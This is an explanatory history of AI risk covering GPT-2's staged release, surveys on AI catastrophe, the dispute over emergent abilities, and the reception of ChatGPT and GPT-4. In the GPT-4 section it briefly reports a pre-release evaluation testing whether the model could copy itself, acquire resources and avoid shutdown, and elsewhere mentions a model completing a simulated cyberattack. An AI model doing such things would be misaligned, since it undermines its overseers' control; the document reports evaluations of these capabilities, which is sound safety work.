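While the participants were rating fake news, a story broke that seemed to confirm that such news would soon be easy to produce. The story was probably OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did much worse on technical ones, and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

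GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, but its design was otherwise nearly the same. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, its improvement over the previous record looked small by one measure and large by another. Accuracy rose from 59% to 63%, while people score above 95%. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell from 99 to 8.6. Showing that either result was a discontinuity would require comparing it with a dated series of earlier results.

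OpenAI warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked content, and automate spam and phishing. It compared the problem with deepfakes and told readers that they would have to become more sceptical of text as well as images. The announcement didn't mention mass death or loss of control. Three of its writers, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also worked on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so it is not surprising that the two list similar fears.

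Because of these risks, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Its staff knew that other laboratories could reproduce the model, but they hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In May OpenAI moved to a "staged release", planning to publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next.

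| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

Before each step, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from the model, how soon others would copy it, whether anyone was already misusing the smaller versions, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger versions. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, for example, examined how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2.

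Many researchers objected to OpenAI withholding the full GPT-2 model. Laboratories normally published their models so that others could check and build on them, and The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged OpenAI to do the same. It also described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Some people compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same online magazine, answered that fakes were easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media to learn what was true. The teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) the day after OpenAI's announcement. It took no final position, but made a case for release because that side had so far had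 little thoughtful input. It agreed with Brundage and colleagues that judging such risks takes experts from several fields.

The objection that others would copy the model was largely right, and secrecy about the method failed within six months. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But none of them had yet published a full-size model, and several had adopted staged releases of their own, so OpenAI had some success in persuading other laboratories to be careful.

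OpenAI's partners at Cornell University tested whether people believed text from GPT-2. In one group, 72% of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result measures what GPT-2 could do with human help. Even so, the gap was worryingly small for a model that made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

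Machine-written text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI reported that existing detectors had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s per cent, and estimated that a usable one would need 99.9% to 99.99%. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds correctly flags 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 human-written posts, so about five in six of the flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it correctly flags 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. Text from larger models was harder to detect, so OpenAI expected the problem to get worse.

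OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019. Synced (2019), a news site about AI, listed the company's closing observations: people found the text convincing, users could adapt the model for misuse, detection was difficult, there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and the field needed standards for studying bias. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no one writing code to do so, and added that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

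This was weak evidence that the original fear had been exaggerated. Convincing machine-written text did not immediately cause a visible wave of fraud, even after the half-size model became public in August. But the public had only the smaller versions during those nine months, and how people used those could not show what they would do with the full model. Nor does it show that the staged release prevented harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without one.

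*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a method that some experts still recommended, but also gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the model itself, and someone leaked the model 12 days later. Developers could still withhold a model over possible misuse, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

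### Large-scale harm in the early surveys

Two surveys covered both catastrophe and deliberate misuse in the near future, so they can settle whether people outside a small circle worried about catastrophe before chatbots. People looking back on these years sometimes say that nobody did. The crime rankings and the GPT-2 dispute can't settle the question, because the people involved were discussing near-term misuse.

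The survey firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 for Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Each person saw five of thirteen problems that AI might cause, chosen at random, so about 770 people rated each one. They estimated how likely it was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and said how important it was for companies and governments to manage it carefully. In the later paper *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe sorted most of the results into three groups:

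| Problem | Average estimated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Surveillance, fake and harmful online content, cyberattacks, data privacy | Highest |
| Self-driving vehicles, AI that acts against its users' values, biased hiring, US–China arms race, medical diagnosis, job losses | About 7% lower |
| Biased criminal justice, critical failures of AI systems | About another 5% lower |

Americans thought the remaining problem, autonomous weapons, was 7.6 percentage points more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States.

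Faked media were among the public's leading concerns, but so were surveillance and privacy. Fraud was not a separate item in the survey and appeared only through phishing, one of several examples in the description of cyberattacks. So the idea that fraud and fakes dominated concern about AI fits the crime specialists better than the public. The news probably affected the public's ranking too, since the survey took place two months after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

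The catastrophe on the list was "critical AI systems failure", described as failures or accidents in military systems or critical infrastructure that could cause "10 percent or more of all humans to die". Respondents put it among the least likely of the thirteen problems, but its average importance, like that of the others, was between "somewhat important" and "very important". Zhang and Dafoe were struck that people rated it as less important than AI that might unintentionally harm individual users. They concluded that respondents had given lower importance ratings to problems they thought unlikely, since the deaths of hundreds of millions of people would obviously matter more if they happened. The ten-year limit also lowered the ratings of any danger that people expected later.

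Several other descriptions included large-scale harm. The one on the arms race mentioned rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons, and the one on autonomous weapons mentioned mass violence by terrorists. None of the thirteen dealt with AI-designed diseases, so the survey can't show whether Americans in 2018 would have worried about those if asked.

The same respondents were also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. About 31% supported developing them and 27% were opposed, compared with 41% and 22% for AI in general. When asked about the long-run effect on humanity, 5% chose "extremely good", 21% "on balance good", 22% "on balance bad" and 12% "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Another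 18% said they didn't know, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Dafoe told MIT Technology Review that there was no consensus that advanced AI would be good for humanity.

With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 12% is about 1.4 points. More than four years before ChatGPT, roughly one American in eight therefore expected a disastrous outcome. They chose it from a list, and few of them may have thought about it before, but at least some must have found it plausible.

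Machine-learning researchers had answered a similar question two years earlier, in May and June 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Respondents gave a probability for each possible long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined more strictly as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "good", 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The average for "extremely bad" was higher, at 9%, because some respondents gave it much more than 5%.

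These figures are not comparable with the public's 12%, which is the share of people who picked the worst outcome, because the researchers' 5% is a probability. If all Americans had believed there was a 9% chance of extinction and a 91% chance of a good outcome, nobody would have picked "extremely bad" as the result they expected. The two surveys can't show which group was more worried about extinction, though they do show that both took the possibility seriously enough to report it.

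The researchers' other answers explain why they seemed unconcerned despite giving such a high probability of disaster. Grace and colleagues showed them part of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought it raised a problem of at least moderate importance, but only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field. Asked how valuable it was to work on the problem at the time, 63% said less valuable than other problems and about 8% said more. This was probably in part because the danger seemed distant. Their combined forecast put the chance of high-level machine intelligence arriving within 45 years at 50%. They also doubted that it would set off the explosion that Good and Yudkowsky had described. The median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within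 two years of reaching that level.

Two-thirds of respondents said that AI progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first. But the median career had lasted only six years, so the typical respondent was comparing two periods of about three years from memory.

Expert concern began before 2016. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports on a survey of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013, describes how some people already saw significant risks to humanity from superintelligent AI, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. Before chatbots, both experts and the public worried about large-scale harm, but they ranked it below dangers they expected sooner. In 2016, nearly half of the researchers wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and only about one in nine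 wanted it to have a lower one.

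## Emergent abilities and the dispute over whether they are real, 2020 to 2026

GPT-2's improvement on the word-prediction test LAMBADA had looked small by one measure and large by another. Once developers had trained families of language models that differed mainly in size, researchers found the same kind of discrepancy on dozens of tests. Overall prediction error fell smoothly as the models grew, but scores on some tasks stayed near zero through several sizes and then rose sharply. Some researchers thought these jumps were real breaks in what the models could do, while others thought the scoring had produced them.

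### Smooth errors and abrupt scores

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The average loss over a large amount of text is the standard measure of a model's prediction error.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that this average follows a power law in the number of parameters N, provided that the model has enough data and computing power:

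loss = (c / N)^0.076

Here c is a constant. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%, whether the original model is tiny or very large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are observed regularities and may fail beyond the tested range.

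A developer can therefore estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, but can't tell from the estimate which tasks the model will be able to do. The first well-known example was GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020 in several sizes up to 175 billion parameters. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the largest 80%. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of ordinary text, so even a huge improvement on them hardly changes the average loss. The paper compares predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season.

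Wei, Tay and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some critical size and then rises well above chance.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) includes results from a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations in training. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

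Another striking example was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Scores stayed flat across several sizes of GPT-3, and even the largest did no better than guessing when shown one worked example first. This led GPT-3's developers to suspect a flaw in its basic design or training objective, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat random guessing without that change of design, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

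The model size at which an ability appears can vary for the same task. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Training technique matters even more. Training models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition helped even at 40 million parameters, a small fraction of the size at which GPT-3 began to manage three-digit addition without such training.

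Those 14 tasks came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests to which hundreds of researchers contributed. Srivastava and colleagues published it in 2022 in *Beyond the Imitation Game* and examined which tasks showed sudden breakthroughs. Tasks that depend mostly on knowledge or memory tended to improve gradually. Breakthroughs were common on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with what they called brittle metrics, which give no credit for a near miss. Several steps and a brittle metric can affect a score in the same way, because one mistake is enough to fail.

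### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a model has to produce a ten-token answer, and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
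| 0.98 | 82% | 0.2 |

Per-token accuracy rises by less than a third from the first row to the second, but the share of fully correct answers rises about twelvefold. A researcher who saw only the middle column might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this arithmetic to explain emergent abilities in general. It assumed that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with size, as in the scaling laws. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so the probability of getting all L tokens right is about e^(−L × loss). If the loss on each token of a ten-token answer halves three times, from 0.8 to 0.1, the success rate rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14% and then 37%. A model with a 0.03% success rate would score zero on a 100-question test about 97% of the time, so a small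 test can make a weak ability look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under the usual all-or-nothing scoring, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

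They also generated many more test questions and went back to all-or-nothing scoring. Every model, even the smallest, now did better than chance. As the arithmetic predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. These results are strong evidence that the smaller models had some ability to do the sums, though they cover only two tasks and one family of models.

For other model families they had to rely on published BIG-bench results. They screened these with a measure of abruptness called the emergence score:

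emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared changes from one size to the next)

The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. Five models with results of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 get a score of 4, because the total rise is four times the typical step between models. Results of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 60 get a score of about 37. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by this score.

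A high score only suggests emergence, so Schaeffer and colleagues also checked cases that Wei had identified by hand. More than 92% of them used one of two all-or-nothing metrics. Exact string match gives credit only if the output is identical to the correct answer, and multiple-choice grade gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The 92% figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-bench results that used these two metrics, since common metrics will appear often in any list. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other scores showed no jumps.

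They then used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the right option. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

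Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced apparent emergent abilities in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt gains. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar curves for networks that classified handwritten characters and digits when they counted only several correct classifications in a row as a success. The experiments show that a metric can create a jump without any break in the underlying performance, but they can't establish that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

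Schaeffer and colleagues also warned about how many combinations of task, metric and model family researchers could examine. BIG-bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper's own figure is about a million), enough that a few curves will look abrupt by chance.

The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Schaeffer's website. Public accounts of it soon went further than the paper itself. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and the article suggested that people could stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper claims only that some of the emergent abilities others had reported appear to be mirages, and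 it explicitly leaves open that large language models may have real ones.

### What a smoother score leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this argument a year earlier. They warned that scoring by exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence, and found that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss improved at model sizes where the usual scores were still close to random. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation. It didn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rose above random. They also found emergence on classification tasks, where an answer is a single choice and errors can't compound.

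Multiple-choice tests pose a further difficulty for the metric argument. The grade on one question jumps when the right option becomes the most probable. If the questions vary in difficulty, this should happen at different model sizes, and the average should rise fairly smoothly. An abrupt rise in the average requires many answers to become correct at about the same size. The smooth Brier scores show that the probabilities changed gradually, but they don't explain why so many answers became correct together.

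GPT-3's addition scores suggest that the metric explains only part of the jump. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, all-or-nothing scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%, which is a more gradual rise but still a very fast one. The loss on a whole answer fell at least twentyfold between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, from at least about 4.6 (−ln 0.01) to about 0.22 (−ln 0.8). Kaplan's law gives a fall of only about 23% in the loss on general text over the same range, so the models improved at addition far faster than at predicting text. The independence assumption is crude, but no plausible correction would close that gap.

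Another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often need all-or-nothing success. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person or nowhere, and an attack on a computer network that completes nine of its ten steps may achieve nothing. In such cases the steep curve accurately shows that a threshold was crossed, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people care about, and say they know of no studies of whether human judgement itself has such thresholds. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly on a pass-or-fail measure but gradually on a finer one.

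Even a curve that looks smooth in hindsight may have been hard to forecast. To predict when a model will be able to do ten-digit sums, researchers have to choose the right fine-grained measure in advance, measure it precisely on small models and hope that its trend continues. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for an ability that nobody has thought to test, because there are no scores to plot, whatever the metric. GPT-3's developers apparently discovered only after training how well it could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). Researchers found its capacity for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, only several months after its wide release to the public.

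In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by the loss they reached in training rather than by size. Models with the same design and training text performed about equally well on a task when their losses were equal, even if one was smaller and had trained for longer. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value, then began to improve. They found this pattern with continuous scores as well as all-or-nothing ones, so the choice of metric does not explain it on those tasks.

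Wei and colleagues had already plotted scores against perplexity, a transformation of the loss, for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models. But perplexity and training computation were so closely correlated in the models they studied that they could not tell which mattered. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used a similar amount of training computation, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a model can do.

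If an ability appears at a fixed loss, it becomes easier to forecast, because developers can predict loss well. They still have to learn the threshold from a model that has already crossed it, so the finding helps estimate when a second company will match an ability that another company's model has, but helps much less with abilities that no model has yet shown. The finding also depends on identical training text, because a loss of 2.0 on one collection of text is not comparable with a loss of 2.0 on another.

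Chance in training can also produce a jump. For *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some artificial tasks, which required the models to handle longer sequences than they had seen in training, each model tended either to learn a general solution or to fail. Larger models succeeded more often. If the success rates at four successive sizes were 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the average would improve steadily, but a researcher who trained one model of each size would most likely see two failures followed by two successes.

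Frontier developers are in that position because training one of the largest models dozens of times would cost too much. Small models on artificial tasks are weak evidence of how often this happens at the frontier. Still, the result weakens any claim of a critical size based on a single model at each size, including nearly all of the claims from 2022.

An ability can appear abruptly while a network's total loss falls smoothly, even when neither chance nor a misleading metric is responsible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a model in which a network learns discrete skills one at a time, starting with those it needs most often. If there are 10,000 skills and each accounts for a tiny part of the loss, the total falls almost smoothly even though the network acquires each skill suddenly. This model fits what researchers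 saw in GPT-3, but so do several others. In a rival model, a network slowly learns separate regularities, and an ability appears when enough of them connect.

### Model size, training time and calendar time

The graphs in the dispute over emergent abilities compare finished models of different sizes. Some abilities also appear abruptly while a single model is training, and in such cases researchers have been able to see what changed inside the network.

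One example involves induction heads, small parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the model reads "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic, reported that induction heads form during a short period early in training. At about the same time, the model gets much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve shows a visible bump. Because loss is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this change.

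Grokking is a sudden improvement on new problems long after a network has learned its training examples. Power and colleagues described it in 2022, after training small networks on problems such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In one case, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do equally well on problems it hadn't seen. It had apparently memorised the answers first and found the general rule much later.

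Nanda and colleagues then worked out in 2023 how such a network does modular addition, and could track the parts responsible, which had been developing gradually well before the score on unseen problems rose. Zhao generalises from this work, recommending that researchers look for hidden measures of progress and test them by intervening, for example by switching off part of a network to see whether the ability disappears. An abrupt rise in a score can therefore come from a real new mechanism that developed gradually. People arguing over whether emergence is "real" often treat a new mechanism and gradual development as alternatives.

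A jump in ability during training may cause a jump across model sizes. If an ability appears once the loss falls below some level, a large model may reach that level before its training ends while a small one may never reach it, so only the large model can do the task when the finished models are compared. But the two kinds of jump need separate evidence. A graph of finished models doesn't show when a model acquired the ability, and grokking in a tiny network trained on clock arithmetic doesn't prove that a commercial language model will learn anything important in the same way.

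Neither kind of jump shows that progress over calendar time was sudden. AI Impacts tests for sudden progress by calculating how many years early a result came, which requires dates, and a graph of score against model size has none. What the public sees depends on which sizes companies build and when they release them. OpenAI went from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to GPT-3's 175 billion in May 2020, a more than hundredfold increase in 15 months. Any ability that first appears between those sizes would have seemed to arrive all at once. If OpenAI had released a model twice as large every two months, people would have seen scores rise steeply but continuously.

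Abilities can also jump over time without any change in model size. Once people learned to ask for intermediate steps, existing models could suddenly solve problems they had previously failed, with no change to their parameters. Better training methods also produce abilities in smaller models. Wei and colleagues cite a method that at first helped language models follow instructions only at 68 billion parameters. Other researchers later got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Composite indices such as the ECI avoid some of these problems by tracking many tests by date, but they can hide an abrupt change in any single test.

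### The dispute in 2026

Recent accounts still use the concept, but with somewhat less confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities in much the same terms as Wei and colleagues, then presents the objection that the jumps disappear under smoother measures. Zhao treats "emergent" as a hypothesis to be tested, not as an explanation. His monograph distinguishes jumps that come from the metric, sharp changes that finite networks only approach as they grow, and the formation of a new mechanism. To tell them apart, he recommends using continuous scores, reporting results separately for easy and hard questions, and testing different prompts with and without worked examples.

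Separating easy from hard questions matters because opposite trends can cancel out in the average. If scores on the easy half of a test fall from 60% to 50% while scores on the hard half rise from 20% to 30%, the average stays at 40%. If scores on the easy half then recover, the average can jump even though scores on the hard half have been improving all along.

The governments' scientific reviews have also changed their account. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stated that growth in specific capabilities had so far been hard to predict. It gave the example of language models that, at a certain scale, became able to add large numbers accurately when prompted to work step by step. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still held that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. But they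 reported that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and that nobody can yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

They used addition again, but by their account the sharp improvement came when people prompted models to work step by step, not gradually as models grew. This is a good example of an ability that nobody foresaw, but the jump came from a change of method, so it provides little evidence about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. The metric argument hardly applies either, since the model's size and the scoring can both stay the same.

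For anticipating dangerous abilities, Schaeffer and colleagues' practical advice has held up better than their description of emergent abilities as a "mirage". They recommend using continuous measures for forecasting, and very large tests when only complete success counts. In tests like the simulated cyberattack that Mythos Preview completed, counting the steps a model completes can give some warning before the first full success. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of and broken into steps, and Bengio and colleagues are right to treat other dangers as a planning problem.

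Researchers outside the companies can no longer repeat most of the 2022 comparisons on the strongest models. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4 in 2023, and other leading developers have often withheld the same information since. Size has also become a less useful horizontal axis, even for those who know it, because improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from letting a model do more computation before it answers. Most later tests of sudden progress have had to use release dates, which are public, instead.

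## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and extinction as a public question, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web on 30 November 2022, and it was the first large language model most people had used. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) called it an overnight sensation built on decades of research, and cited estimates of 100 million users by January. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported more than 30 million users after two months, citing two people with knowledge of the numbers. Even the lower figure represents much faster growth than Instagram's, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

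### What was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff had expected little from ChatGPT. Some thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, and Meta's recent attempts were discouraging. BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days.

Heaven interviewed several of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, said the company had viewed ChatGPT as a "research preview", meant largely to collect feedback on its flaws. Liam Fedus, a scientist there, said they hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". ChatGPT used the same underlying language model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had announced in January 2022. Fedus's colleague John Schulman said standard benchmarks showed little difference between the two. Jan Leike added that programmers had been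 able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

InstructGPT was OpenAI's attempt to make a language model do what people asked. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a request for a recipe with more requests for recipes, because lists of such requests exist on the web. OpenAI therefore had people write good answers for the model to imitate. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model would rate highly. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added examples of conversation, which Fedus said helped a great deal.

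ChatGPT crossed a threshold in ease of use, since anyone who could type a question could now get a useful answer. It also surprised people who had missed GPT-3 in 2020, because they saw two and a half years of progress at once. It was not a discontinuity on benchmarks, but the benchmarks of 2022 hardly measured conversation, so they may not have captured part of a real improvement.

### GPT-4 and the claims made for it

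OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. It had finished training the model the previous August and spent the intervening months testing it. That delay is partly why the public saw two apparent leaps in one winter.

The most famous claim for GPT-4 concerned the bar exam, which qualifies American lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model in the top 10% of candidates on a simulated exam, with 298 points out of 400, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%, with 213. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the top-10% figure matched a comparison with February candidates, many of whom are retaking an exam they failed in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 ranked below the 69th percentile, and among those who passed it ranked at about the 48th. The gain of 85 points, about a fifth of the scale,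 is the same whatever the comparison group, but converting it into percentiles made it look like a rise from the bottom of the candidates to the top.

OpenAI wrote that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation. It had also accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They relied heavily on examples from their own sessions with an early version of the model, and admitted that this approach was somewhat subjective and informal. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that tested GPT-4 before its release, found it ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources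 and avoiding shutdown. Both studies describe one model at one date, so they can't show whether it departed from the trend.

### How extinction entered politics

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". No leading laboratory announced a pause.

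On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His immediate worry was that fake pictures, videos and text would leave people unable to tell what was true. He also feared that people would lose control of AI as it became smarter than them, and he gave faster progress as the reason. He had once thought AI that smart was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

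On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement was so short, people could sign it without agreeing on how AI might cause extinction or how soon.

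In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes during the war. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. The declaration did not mention extinction, but the governments that signed it had formally accepted, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

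### What people told pollsters in 2023

On 3 April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46% were very or somewhat concerned and 40% were not. In May a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. Threatening civilisation is vaguer and milder than ending the human race, which probably explains part of the difference.

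Deepfakes worried far more people than extinction did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) cite a later YouGov survey of 1,000 people in which 85% were concerned about "the spread of misleading video and audio deep fakes", more than about any other item. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered voters, about 80% considered AI-spread misinformation an important concern. The 39-point gap between YouGov's figures for deepfakes and extinction is too wide to be explained by sampling error, but the two surveys also differed in ways other than the risk in question.

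Questions about jobs gave less consistent results:

| Survey | What it asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs | 75% |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Concerned about mass unemployment | 68% |
| YouGov | Concerned about replacement of jobs | 50% |

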